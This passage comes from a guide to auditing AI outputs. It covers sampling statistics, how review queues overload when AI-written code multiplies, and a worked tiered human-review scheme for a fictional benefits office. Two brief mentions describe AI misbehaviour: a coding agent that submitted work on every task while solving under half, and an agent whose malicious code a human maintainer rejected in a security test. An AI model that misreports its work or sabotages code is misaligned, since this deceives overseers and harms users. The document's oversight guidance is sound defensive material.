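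A standard margin of error can hide this problem. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) points out that a "margin of error of ±5% at a 95% confidence level" often just means a random sample of 385 documents. To measure recall that precisely, an auditor may need 385 *relevant* documents. If 2% of the collection is relevant, that means checking more than 19,000 documents. In the Redgrave study, the interval for the human team's recall, based on the 73 relevant documents, was 52% to 75%.

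Lawyers also became attached to samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of 2 percentage points. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls this an "odd fixation". The margin is 2 points when about half of the documents are relevant. At 1% elusion, it falls to about 0.4 points, but that still leaves a 40% margin of error on the estimated number of missed documents. An auditor should therefore choose the sample size after deciding what to measure and estimating how common errors are.

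### When the sample contains no errors

If a share *p* of outputs is wrong, an auditor who checks *n* of them at random has a probability of

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

of seeing at least one error. This assumes that the auditor recognises every error and that the sample is a small part of the total.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Almost 100% |
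| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 26% |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the error rate when an auditor finds no errors. If 1% of outputs were wrong, 300 checks would have only a 5% chance of finding no errors, so the upper 95% bound after 300 clean checks is about 1%. In general, the bound after *n* clean checks is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 appears because the chance of *n* clean checks at a small error rate *p* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *e*^(−*np*), and *e*⁻³ is about 5%.

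The rule applies only if the sample contains no errors. If the auditor finds one error in 300 checks, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%. Three hundred clean checks also don't show that the system is free of errors, since a system that gets one output in 1,000 wrong would pass 74% of the time.

### When a language model makes the final decision

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a California antitrust case, LinkedIn planned to have Relativity aiR decide which of 204,444 documents were relevant. People would check samples from each category of the model's decisions. The plaintiffs didn't challenge this arrangement but asked for error rates and elusion estimates, among other things.

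In June 2026, Judge Laurel Beeler refused. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, the agreed rules required LinkedIn only to disclose that it was using TAR, and the plaintiffs had not identified a specific gap in the documents they received. Two lawyers at DLA Piper, one of them a retired judge, called it the first federal decision to accept generative AI in this role. The decision doesn't bind other courts or establish how accurate the review was. DLA Piper (2026) still considers recall, precision and elusion important in a defensible review, even when the other side can't demand them.

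A week later, a court in the same district approved an agreed protocol for *James v. Cerebras Systems*. It requires logs of changes to the model's instructions, sampling of the null set at 95% confidence, and an elusion rate of no more than 3%, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). An elusion limit is easy to verify but doesn't determine recall. If 100,000 documents are discarded, 3% elusion means the review missed 3,000 relevant ones. Recall is then 75% if the review found 9,000 relevant documents, but 25% if it found 1,000.

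ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* contrasts the two cases, and the advice in its title also applies to buyers of AI services. Before signing a contract, the buyer should secure the right to sample outputs at random, including those the supplier's system rejected.

Ahmadia and colleagues recommend testing a language model on about 1,000 randomly chosen documents before using it on the full collection. Whoever writes the model's instructions should not label the test documents or see what is in them, because they could otherwise tailor the instructions to the test. A second audit at the end shows whether later documents or human corrections have changed the result. A new model, new instructions or a substantially different set of documents may require another test. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells aiR, but this advice would apply equally to a competitor's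 product.

They also recommend that people read some of the model's explanations for its decisions. A faulty explanation can reveal a problem even when the decision is correct. But a plausible explanation may not reflect how the model reached its decision, and it can make reviewers too trusting, so reading explanations can't replace the random sample.

### Choosing which outputs to sample

In a simple random sample, every output has the same chance of selection. In a stratified sample, the auditor divides the outputs into groups and samples each one separately, as in the Broiler Chicken protocol. Suppose an organisation released 100,000 outputs last year and its auditor can check 600 of them. The organisation classed 10,000 as high-risk, of which 5% are wrong, and 90,000 as low-risk, of which 0.5% are wrong, so the overall error rate is 0.95%.

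| | Simple random | Stratified, half from each group |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk outputs checked | about 540 | 300 |
| High-risk outputs checked | about 60 | 300 |
| Errors found, on average | 6 | 17 |
| Margin of error, all outputs | ±0.8 points | ±0.8 points |
| Margin of error, high-risk outputs | ±5.5 points | ±2.5 points |

The margins are approximate. Stratifying gives a much better estimate for high-risk outputs without making the overall estimate worse, but the auditor has to weight each group by its real size. Without weighting, 17 errors in 600 checks would give an error rate of almost 3%, about three times the true figure.

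In a risk-weighted sample, an output's chance of selection rises with its risk score. To estimate the overall error rate, the auditor weights each error found by one divided by its chance of selection, so an error with a 1 in 10 chance counts as 10 and one with a 1 in 1,000 chance counts as 1,000. This method finds many errors when the risk scores are good, but when they are poor, a single error in an output scored as safe can change the estimate a lot. The estimate can't account for outputs that have no chance of selection, so even those with the lowest scores need some chance.

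Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a simple random sample for most lawsuits, because it is easy to explain and tests the final result as a whole. It is also a sensible way to begin auditing a new AI system, when nobody knows where the errors are. Stratifying is better when an important group is small. A simple random sample of 3,000 from the Broiler Chicken collection would include only about 130 of the documents identified as relevant, instead of 500.

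### Why complaints are not enough

Complaints come from people who noticed an error, were harmed by it and thought complaining was worthwhile. A customer who receives too much money is unlikely to report it. When complaints fall by half, the system may have improved or the complaints form may have become harder to find.

Checking only the cases that reviewers or software flag has a similar limitation. If staff flag 200 of 10,000 outputs and half of those are wrong, the organisation has found 100 errors. The other 9,800 outputs might contain no errors or 500, and checking more flagged cases won't show how many.

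Complaints and flags can still reveal a kind of error that the auditor hadn't considered. The organisation can then search for similar outputs, or make them a separate group in the next stratified sample. But it should not add the reported cases to the random sample, because including known errors would inflate the estimated error rate.

### Rare but severe errors

In an error rate, a misspelled name and a wrongly cancelled insurance policy each count as one error. Suppose 1% of an insurer's letters contain a minor mistake that costs $10 to correct, and one letter in 10,000 wrongly cancels a policy, at an average cost of $50,000. The minor mistakes in 10,000 letters then cost $1,000 in total, compared with $50,000 for the one wrongful cancellation. An auditor who checks 300 letters at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one minor mistake but only a 3% chance of finding a wrongful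 cancellation.

By the rule of three, showing that severe errors affect fewer than one letter in 10,000 would take about 30,000 checks without finding one. Sampling only the letters that could contain such an error takes far fewer checks. If one letter in 100 cancels a policy and one in 10,000 does so wrongly, 1% of cancellation letters are wrong, and a random sample of 300 of them has a 95% chance of including at least one wrongful cancellation.

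The insurer should also have someone review every cancellation before it takes effect, and use the audit to estimate how many errors the reviewer misses. Seeded test items can show whether reviewers would recognise a type of severe error that has not yet occurred. When an auditor finds a severe error, the insurer should investigate even if the overall error rate is acceptable.

### When the auditor is wrong

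The calculations so far assume that the auditor is always right. In the Redgrave study, the expert and the first reviewers agreed on only 32% of the documents that either considered relevant. Cormack and Grossman cite earlier comparisons between professional reviewers in which this overlap ranged from 16% to 35%. When one expert judged the same documents again later, the overlap between the two rounds was 60% to 81%. Some of the 24 relevant documents that the Redgrave reviewers "missed" may therefore reflect reasonable differences of opinion.

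An auditor's mistakes matter most when real errors are rare. Suppose 1% of outputs are wrong, and the auditor recognises 80% of those errors but also wrongly faults 1% of the correct outputs. The auditor will report an error rate of about 1.8%, and more than half of the reported errors will be false. If *c* is the share of real errors that the auditor recognises and *f* is the share of correct outputs that the auditor wrongly faults, then

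true error rate = (reported rate − *f*) ÷ (*c* − *f*).

Here that gives (1.79% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%) = 1%. The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimates of *c* and *f*. If *f* were 1.5%, the same reported rate would imply a true error rate of about 0.4%.

A second expert can help by separately judging every output the auditor faulted and a random sample of those the auditor accepted. Rechecking only the faulted outputs would remove false errors but not find missed ones, so it could only lower the reported error rate.

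Ahmadia and colleagues suggest another check, in which the auditor first works blind, then sees the original decisions and reconsiders any disagreements. This should catch slips, but it can't correct a mistake that the auditor and the original reviewer both made. Seeing the original answer might also persuade the auditor to abandon a correct judgement. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend logging every change, so the organisation can report the error rate before and after the second look.

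Incentives can bias an audit too. Under the Broiler Chicken protocol, the expert may work for the party whose review is being tested. The other side receives copies of the missed documents that the expert calls relevant, but not of those the expert calls irrelevant. An expert who wrongly calls a missed document irrelevant therefore improves the party's result, and the other side can't easily detect the error. An organisation can reduce this risk by choosing an auditor who doesn't report to the manager of the AI system.

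### After a failed audit

The organisation should decide what counts as failure before it draws the sample. Suppose it wants to reject any system with an error rate of 1% or more. It could check 300 outputs and allow no errors, but a system with an error rate of 0.5% would fail that test 78% of the time. If it checks 1,500 outputs and allows up to eight errors, the system with the 0.5% error rate fails only about 34% of the time. A system with a 1% error rate has a 4% to 5% chance of passing either test.

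Repeating a failed audit without changing anything weakens this protection. A system with a 5% chance of passing each audit has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three.

Under the Broiler Chicken protocol, if the discarded documents still include many relevant ones that are neither marginal nor duplicates, the party continues its review and repeats the validation as needed. The special master settles any disagreement. When an audit finds errors in AI outputs, the right response depends on how much harm the errors do and whether they share a cause.

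If the errors are minor and their cause is unclear, the organisation can start by sampling more outputs from the groups where the errors appeared. Correcting only the errors in the first sample would achieve very little. In the earlier example audit, the auditor found only 15 of the roughly 1,000 documents that the review had missed.

If released outputs can still cause harm, the organisation should withdraw or correct them. This is easier when the errors share a cause. If 12 of 15 wrong letters came from the same faulty template, for example, staff can find every letter that used it. Without a shared cause, they may have to recheck everything released since the last successful audit. Audits should therefore be frequent, since a monthly audit leaves far fewer outputs to recheck than an annual one.

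A severe error with no known cause justifies a return to full review, in which a person checks every new output before release. The organisation should audit that review too, because human reviewers in the Redgrave study rejected about a third of the relevant documents they saw. The Broiler Chicken protocol requires the same 3,000-document sample whether people or software did most of the sorting.

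Ahmadia and colleagues list several possible repairs, including lowering the software's cut-off, rewriting a language model's instructions and having different people repeat the review. They advise against assuming that a repair worked. The next audit needs a fresh random sample, because staff may have adjusted the system to handle the errors in the old one.

They also acknowledge that the two sides in a lawsuit may agree to accept a disappointing result when improving it would cost too much. An insurer or employer has less justification for doing so, because the people affected by its errors usually have no say in the decision.

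## AI-written code: when review becomes the bottleneck

Returning to full review after a failed audit works only if reviewers can keep up with new outputs. Software companies are finding it hard to keep up because AI tools have sped up writing code far more than reading it.

Most development teams review code through pull requests. A developer or coding agent changes a separate copy of the project, then submits a pull request to add the changes to the main version. Another developer inspects the request and can comment, ask for revisions or approve it for merging. A pull request covers a finished piece of work, while each permission prompt described earlier covers a single agent action. Reviewers can therefore choose when to read a pull request, but the change normally has to wait until they do.

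### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they each merged per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026. The company supplied the data on condition of anonymity and took no part in the analysis.

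The company reached the target in the tenth month, when it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. AI use probably accounts for only part of the increase. By the main estimate, it raised a developer's output by about 46%, but developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some other statistical methods gave smaller effects. The company also put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects, so most firms should expect a smaller gain.

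| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of developers also grew, so the company's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, and each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the code per reviewer probably more than doubled.

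People reviewed more pull requests than before, even though the percentage they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the percentages in the table apply to the same periods, people commented on about 65 of the 310, up from 39 of the 100. The number that no person reviewed rose much faster, from about 11 to about 99.

Most of the additional human reviews were approvals without a comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. It is hard to believe that the new code needed so much less discussion than the old, although a reviewer may read good code closely and have nothing to add.

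Reviewers don't seem to have given AI-authored code less scrutiny. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-authored ones were about as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision. Review therefore seems to have thinned more because of the total volume, and the company's later decision to let AI tools approve some changes, than because of any special trust in AI code.

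Delays grew and then partly receded. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from the first saved change to merging. This company-wide figure fell in early 2026, mainly because fewer pull requests went through a full review, so the drop does not mean that reviewers had caught up. Among pull requests that received a written comment from a person, the slowest tenth still took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

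### What flat revert rates can show

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one caused a problem. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company, and an individual developer's share did not rise after they adopted AI. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because reverts should have risen faster than other pull requests if reviewers had been approving large amounts of obviously broken code.

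An unchanged revert rate is weak evidence that code quality stayed the same. A faulty change is reverted only if somebody notices the fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. Suppose 4% of changes are faulty and developers revert half of them, so the revert rate is 2%. If the faulty share rises to 6% but developers revert only a third of them, the rate is still 2%. This could easily happen when fewer people read the code, because fewer people can then recognise a fault.

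A steady rate can also hide a growing number of failures. With three times as many pull requests, even a slightly lower share of reverts means many more reverts, and each faulty change may have caused trouble for customers before somebody reverted it.

He and colleagues therefore also looked at bug fixes. Within a week after an AI-authored pull request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which suggests that these developers were simply busier. The researchers couldn't see whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change, and they had no data on security incidents or on how hard the code will be to maintain.

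Reverts also don't measure whether anyone still understands the code. Developers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said they reviewed fewer pull requests when working with AI and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield propose that independent auditors pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it at short notice, without AI help. If nobody could explain an important part, development of that work would stop until somebody could. The proposal is aimed at leading AI laboratories and still needs a trial.

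Bodkin and colleagues also found evidence of less thorough review in open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per 1,000 lines on pull requests with detectable AI use as they had on pull requests in early 2024. For other pull requests the figure was 46%, though some of those probably contained AI code that the researchers couldn't detect. AI tools may also write wordier code, which would reduce comments per line even if reviewers were equally careful. People still formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detected AI use, the same as before, so a company that tracked only whether a review took place would have missed the decline in comments.

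### More code, but few more releases

In the working paper *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website that hosts software projects. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier, and estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

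| Measure of output | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests submitted | 2.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to work that people still do, such as reviewing pull requests and preparing releases. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, where a value below 1 means that the two are complements. If human effort at a stage stays fixed, even an unlimited supply of code can multiply that stage's output by no more than

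(1 − *θ*)^(−1/3),

where *θ* is the percentage by which output initially rises when the supply of code rises by 1%. If *θ* is 0.5, the limit is about 1.26. To gain more than 26%, the organisation would have to increase the human effort as well, or make it more effective.

But review can explain only part of the gap. The largest drop, from 17.3 to 2.8, occurs before anyone submits a pull request, and may reflect wordy code or discarded experiments. One release can also contain more improvements than the last, so counting releases may understate the benefit to users. The researchers found more new apps in four app marketplaces but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months, so removing every delay in review would not guarantee demand for the software.

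### Why a nearly full queue is slow

Suppose one reviewer needs six minutes for an average change and can therefore handle 10 an hour. If *a* changes arrive each hour on average, the average time from submission to decision, including the review itself, is

time in the system = 1/(10 − *a*) hours.

| Arrivals per hour | Utilisation | Average time in the system | Average number of changes in the system |
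|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 60 minutes | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 120 minutes | 19 |

Arrivals rise by 19% between the first row and the last, but the time in the system quadruples because changes arrive in clusters. A reviewer who is busy 80% of the time has enough slack to clear one cluster before the next, while one who is busy 95% of the time usually doesn't. Idle minutes earlier in the day don't help because the reviewer can't read changes that nobody has submitted yet. At 10 or more arrivals an hour, the average queue length grows without limit.

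The formula assumes that changes arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are very long. The formula also assumes that a single reviewer takes changes in order and always works at the same average speed, and that developers never withdraw a change. It gives a long-run average, and at 9.5 arrivals an hour the queue can take weeks to build up, so a team may not notice at first that it has taken on too much.

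Real queues are often worse because developers submit bursts of changes before a deadline and reviewers send some changes back for revision. If a quarter of changes return once and the second review takes as long as the first, 8 new changes an hour require 10 reviews, which take up all the reviewer's time.

Constant speed is the least realistic assumption, because people hurry when work piles up. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, a reviewer who spends 30 seconds less on each change cuts the average time in the system from 120 minutes to about 43. The whole team can see the faster turnaround immediately, but faults the reviewer misses may not appear for months.

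Hurrying can hide the overload completely. Suppose arrivals double from 8 to 16 an hour and the reviewer speeds up just enough to keep the average wait at 30 minutes. The reviewer must then work at a rate of 18 changes an hour, spending 3 minutes and 20 seconds on each instead of 6 minutes. The average wait stays the same, but each change gets little more than half as much attention. Managers should therefore track review time and the catch rate for seeded faults as well as the wait, and should not aim to keep every reviewer fully occupied.

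### Giving reviewers less to do

**Smaller changes** are easier to understand and make the queue more predictable, because one huge pull request delays everything behind it. Suppose nine changes in ten take 3 minutes to review and the tenth takes 33, for an average of 6 minutes. At 9 arrivals an hour, a change waits 88 minutes on average before its review begins, compared with 27 minutes if every review took exactly 6.

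AI tools currently tend to make pull requests larger. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median AI-authored pull request after the target was announced changed 66 lines, against 41 for the others. Asking developers or agents to split their work shifts some of the effort from reviewers to them. If they split it badly, the reviewer has to reconstruct the design from fragments that each look harmless alone. Splitting also doesn't reduce the total amount of code, so it isn't enough for a team whose reviewers have too much to read.

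Automated tests run the code and check whether it behaves as expected. Agents often submit work that fails such checks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports trials on 50 tasks in which one AI model submitted work every time but, according to an independent check, solved the task only 44% of the time. Running the check before review would spare people from reading the failed submissions.

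Running tests before human review saves less time than it seems to if the agent repairs the failing code and resubmits it, because a person still has to read the repaired version. Tests mainly prevent repeat reviews. In the example where a quarter of changes come back, tests that caught all those problems beforehand would reduce the load from 10 reviews an hour to 8, turning a queue that grows without limit into a 30-minute one. The work shifts to whoever writes and maintains the tests. If an agent misunderstands the task and writes both the code and the tests, it may make the same mistake in both.

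AI reviewers read the code and give an opinion instead of running it. The company relied on them heavily without a jump in reverts, but, as explained above, that doesn't show how many bugs they missed.

**Risk tiers** let low-risk changes through with less human review, much as MASAI sent most mammograms to one reader. The time saved depends on how long those changes would have taken to review. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, exempting a fifth of the changes would cut the average time from 120 minutes to 25 if they took as long to review as the others. But low-risk changes are usually quick to read. If the exempt fifth take 2 minutes each, the rest must average 7 minutes, and the average time falls only to about an hour.

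If a serious fault slips into the low tier, customers and the staff who repair it bear the consequences. A company should therefore decide in advance which changes qualify for it, as He and colleagues recommend, because a team under pressure may otherwise skip whichever reviews are inconvenient. In the open-source projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, people reviewed fewer than 30% of the pull requests from accounts that submitted them in very large numbers. Many of these may have been routine updates, but volume alone is a poor reason for a lighter check. Code that handles passwords, payments or the AI system's own permissions should stay in the top tier, where a careful reviewer can stop even deliberate sabotage. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, for example, a human maintainer rejected malicious code from an agent.

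### Rearranging the queue

**A limit on unfinished work** stops developers from submitting new changes while too many others are waiting. Suppose the reviewer in the example accepts at most five changes at a time, including the one under review, and developers write nothing while all five places are full. At 9.5 attempted submissions an hour, the average time from submission to the end of review falls from 120 minutes to about 17, but the reviewer completes only about 8.1 changes an hour.

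If developers keep writing and hold the extra changes on their own computers, the delay only moves to where nobody measures it, and the changes may become outdated while they wait. The limit works better if a developer who reaches it has to review a colleague's work before submitting more, because time that would have gone to writing code then goes to review.

A shared pool of reviewers prevents one person from being idle while another has a backlog. If two reviewers have separate queues and each receives 9 changes an hour, each change takes an average of 60 minutes. If both take the next change from a single queue, the average drops to about 32 minutes.

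That calculation assumes both people can review everything equally fast. If unfamiliar code makes each review take 5% longer, nearly all the benefit disappears. If reviews take 10% longer, the two reviewers are busy 99% of the time and the average rises to more than five hours. Pooling is therefore a good idea among people who know the same code, but it can backfire across a whole company unless there is also spare capacity. To make it work, people have to spend time learning one another's projects.

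At the company He and colleagues studied, a few people did a very large number of reviews, so there may have been room to share the work more evenly. Counting reviewers would be misleading, though, because adding ten developers who approve everything adds no useful review.

### Accepting more risk or less code

**Reversible releases** limit the damage from errors that reviewers miss. A company might release a change to 1% of its users first, with a switch that restores the old version. If staff catch a fault within an hour, it affects 1% of users for that hour instead of, say, everyone for a day, which cuts exposure by a factor of 2,400. A quick review is then more reasonable for some changes.

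But the first users bear the risk, and staff need to monitor the release instead of reading the code. The approach also works only for faults that show up quickly and effects that somebody can undo. Restoring the old code won't recover a stolen password or recall a letter to a customer. Risk tiers should therefore depend on whether the company can reverse a change's effects, not just the code.

**Slower generation** is the only one of these remedies that directly reduces the amount of code. Cutting arrivals from 9.5 an hour to 8 reduces the average time from 120 minutes to 30 without requiring anyone to read faster. The drawback is lost output, including bug fixes, which He and colleagues found grew faster than pull requests overall.

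The loss may be smaller than the fall in code suggests, because little of the extra code in Demirer and colleagues' data led to extra releases. Slowing down also saves money. At the company with the doubling target, monthly spending on one coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. A company could spend some of that money on review, or ask developers to read each other's code in some of the time they save on writing.

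Developers have little reason to slow down while their employer judges them by the number of changes they merge. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review, and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. Comment counts would measure thoroughness badly, because reviewers can raise them with trivial remarks. The catch rate for seeded faults would be harder to game and would show whether faster output was making the company worse at catching mistakes.

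## A worked review scheme for 5,000 AI outputs a week

An organisation can avoid much of this overload by working out, before it switches an AI system on, how many hours of review it will need. This example uses an invented British benefits office where AI drafts 5,000 decisions and letters a week. All the office's figures, including the caseload, review times and error rates, are assumptions that a real office would have to replace with its own.

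### Sorting drafts by stakes

The office assigns each type of draft to a tier based on how badly a mistake would hurt the claimant, whether anyone could undo the harm, and what the law requires. If these criteria point to different tiers, the office uses the strictest one.

| Tier | Drafts a week | Examples | Harm from a mistake | Can the office undo it? | Significant decision in law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
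| High | 200 | Stopping a benefit, alleging fraud | Debt, eviction, hunger | Often not | Yes |
| Medium | 800 | Renewing an award, adjusting its amount | A slightly wrong payment | Yes, with a back payment | Yes |
| Low | 4,000 | Confirming a phone number, moving an appointment | A wasted call or journey | Yes, quickly | No |

Canada's federal government uses similar criteria to assess whole automation projects. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* covers effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, as well as how long a decision lasts and whether it can be reversed.

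The office doesn't count a suspension as reversible because, although restarting a payment takes only a minute, the claimant may already have missed the rent. Suspensions can also be legally risky. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically suspending and deactivating drivers' accounts, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Uber has appealed.

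The law also limits what can go in the low tier. In its draft guidance, the ICO treats approving or refusing a benefit as a decision with legal effect, for which spot checks are not enough. The benefits office therefore keeps every award and refusal out of the low tier, however small the amount. It could instead accept that some awards are solely automated and provide the legal safeguards. But for a disability benefit, which depends on health data, it would also need either the claimant's explicit consent or both a law authorising the decision and a "substantial public interest" condition.

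These rules may change. The ICO is due to produce a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the code was still forthcoming in November 2026.

Some drafts that look harmless belong in the medium tier. A reminder to send in a document belongs there if the office's software closes the claim when the deadline passes, because someone could lose their benefit if the date is wrong. A change of bank details also belongs there, because a fraudster might request it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists five criteria for deciding how much freedom to give AI in software security, including this kind of exposure to attack and how easily someone can verify the result.

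The office sets the tiers first and then uses the AI model's own risk score, which can move a draft up but never down.

### Counting the hours

| Work | Assumptions | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes reviews | 200 cases × 2 people × 15 minutes | 100 |
| Medium-stakes reviews | 800 cases × 6 minutes | 80 |
| Low-stakes audit | 300 outputs × 5 minutes | 25 |
| Disagreements | 20 cases × 30 minutes | 10 |
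| Total | | 215 |

Giving every draft one six-minute review would take 500 hours a week. The tiered scheme takes less than half that time, even though each high-stakes case gets 30 minutes of review instead of six. It saves time because nobody reads the 3,700 low-stakes outputs. If 1% of those are wrong, the office sends out 37 faulty letters a week without knowing which ones.

The ICO's *Human review* is a useful guide to staffing and running such a scheme. It is part of an audit framework that the regulator launched in October 2024, as The National Law Review's *UK ICO Launches New Data Protection Audit Framework* reports. *Human review* still cites the old Article 22, so the office should read it alongside the newer draft guidance. The ICO expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time for each task, but doesn't suggest a number of cases.

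The office schedules each reviewer for 20 hours of review a week but plans to fill only 80% of that time, because outputs wait longer when reviewers are almost fully booked. That leaves 16 hours per person, so the 215 hours of weekly review require 14 reviewers (215 ÷ 16 = 13.4, rounded up). Reviewing every output once would require 32 reviewers.

The scheme needs all 14 reviewers at work. If three are away, the 215 hours of work take up 98% of the other 11 reviewers' time. An office whose staff are absent 15% of the time, including holidays, would need to employ 17 reviewers. The 215 hours don't include rewriting rejected drafts, which caseworkers do.

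The office would see about 20 disagreements a week if 10% of high-stakes drafts were wrong, and each reviewer independently caught 80% of the wrong drafts and rejected 4% of the correct ones. About six of the disagreements would be over wrong drafts that one reviewer had missed, and about 14 would be false alarms. A single reviewer would approve four of the 20 wrong drafts, while two reviewers would both approve fewer than one. If the reviewers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, as in the face identification example, they would both approve more than two.

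Changing the AI model can change how many reviewers are needed, even if accuracy stays almost the same. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. If the office routed work that way, the difference would be 480 drafts a week, or 48 hours at six minutes each, which is the work of three reviewers.

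### A reviewer's day

Rounding up from 13.4 to 14 reviewers leaves nine hours a week, which the office spends on checking the reviewers. Five hours go on ten high-stakes test cases, each of which two people review. The other four go on 40 extra medium-stakes reviews, made up of 30 test cases and ten blind second reviews of real cases. An average day then looks like this:

| Work | Items | Minutes |
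|---|---|---|
| High-stakes reviews | 6 | 90 |
| Medium-stakes reviews | 12 | 72 |
| Low-stakes audits | About 4 | 21 |
| Disagreements | One every three or four days | 9 |
| Unfilled time | | 48 |
| Total | | 240 |

The reviewer works in blocks of 30 to 45 minutes and takes real breaks between them, because evidence from airports suggests that breaks reduce distress. A morning might consist of three high-stakes cases, some time answering claimants' calls, then six medium-stakes cases. The 48 unfilled minutes leave time for difficult cases and busy days.

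### Pairing and the blind second review

In a high-stakes case, the first reviewer checks the facts, arithmetic and reasoning in the AI's draft against the claimant's file. The second reviewer starts with only the file and records a decision, an amount and a short reason before reading the AI's draft. Neither sees the other's verdict until both have finished. The second reviewer may change their answer after reading the draft, but the log keeps both versions.

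The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers should judge a case before seeing the AI's draft. Doing so helped trainee teachers with written scenarios, and a benefits file is more like those than like a faint heart murmur. But working without the draft may take longer. If the second review took 25 minutes instead of 15, the office would need 17 reviewers at work instead of 14.

Both reviewers give a reason for each approval or rejection, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends, so that approving is not the easier choice.

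With 14 reviewers, the office can use a round-robin rota. The reviewers form seven new pairs each week, and after 13 weeks everyone has worked once with everyone else, so no two people work together long enough to develop shared habits. Each pair handles 30 high-stakes cases in its week, including the test cases, which is far too few to judge the pair's performance. The software chooses which of the two reviews each case first.

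The ICO expects reviewers to be independent and able to influence senior decisions, and wants their job descriptions to reflect the reporting lines. In this office, reviewers report to the head of appeals, not the manager who promised savings from the AI system. The rota never pairs a supervisor with someone they supervise.

### Test cases

Of the 30 medium-stakes test cases each week, 20 contain a planted error and 10 are correct but look suspicious. Without the correct ones, reviewers could get a perfect score by rejecting anything odd. The software stops every test case before it can reach a claimant.

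If reviewers catch about 80% of the planted medium-stakes errors, three months of results are enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about 5 percentage points. Even after a year, an individual reviewer's catch rate is accurate only to within about 9 points, so the office should use it to choose training and not to set pay.

Somebody also has to write the cases. Showing each one to five reviewers would cut the new medium-stakes cases needed from 30 a week to six, but would give reviewers more chances to warn each other. Real errors from past audits, with the personal details changed, are probably the best source.

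Planted errors may be easier to spot than the AI's own. To check for this, Ghanem proposes dividing the share of the AI's own errors that a reviewer misses by the share of independently planted errors that they miss. Suppose first reviewers miss 10% of the planted errors in high-stakes cases, but 20% of the real errors that their partners catch. The ratio is 2, so the planted errors make the reviewers look better than they are. The true ratio could be higher, because this calculation leaves out errors that both partners missed.

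The ICO also suggests "mystery shopping", in which a reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately misleading information. It gives no example, but a reviewer who rejects a faulty test draft could then get a message claiming that the system had rechecked its answer. This would show whether reviewers abandon a sound judgement under pressure, which ordinary seeded items don't measure. The office should use only fictional cases and tell staff in advance that such tests take place, or staff may start to distrust real files.

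### Disagreements and escalation

When two reviewers disagree, a third person arbitrates and has 30 minutes to look for evidence that could settle the case, for example by calling the claimant. If the draft would stop a benefit, the office keeps paying it until the arbitrator decides.

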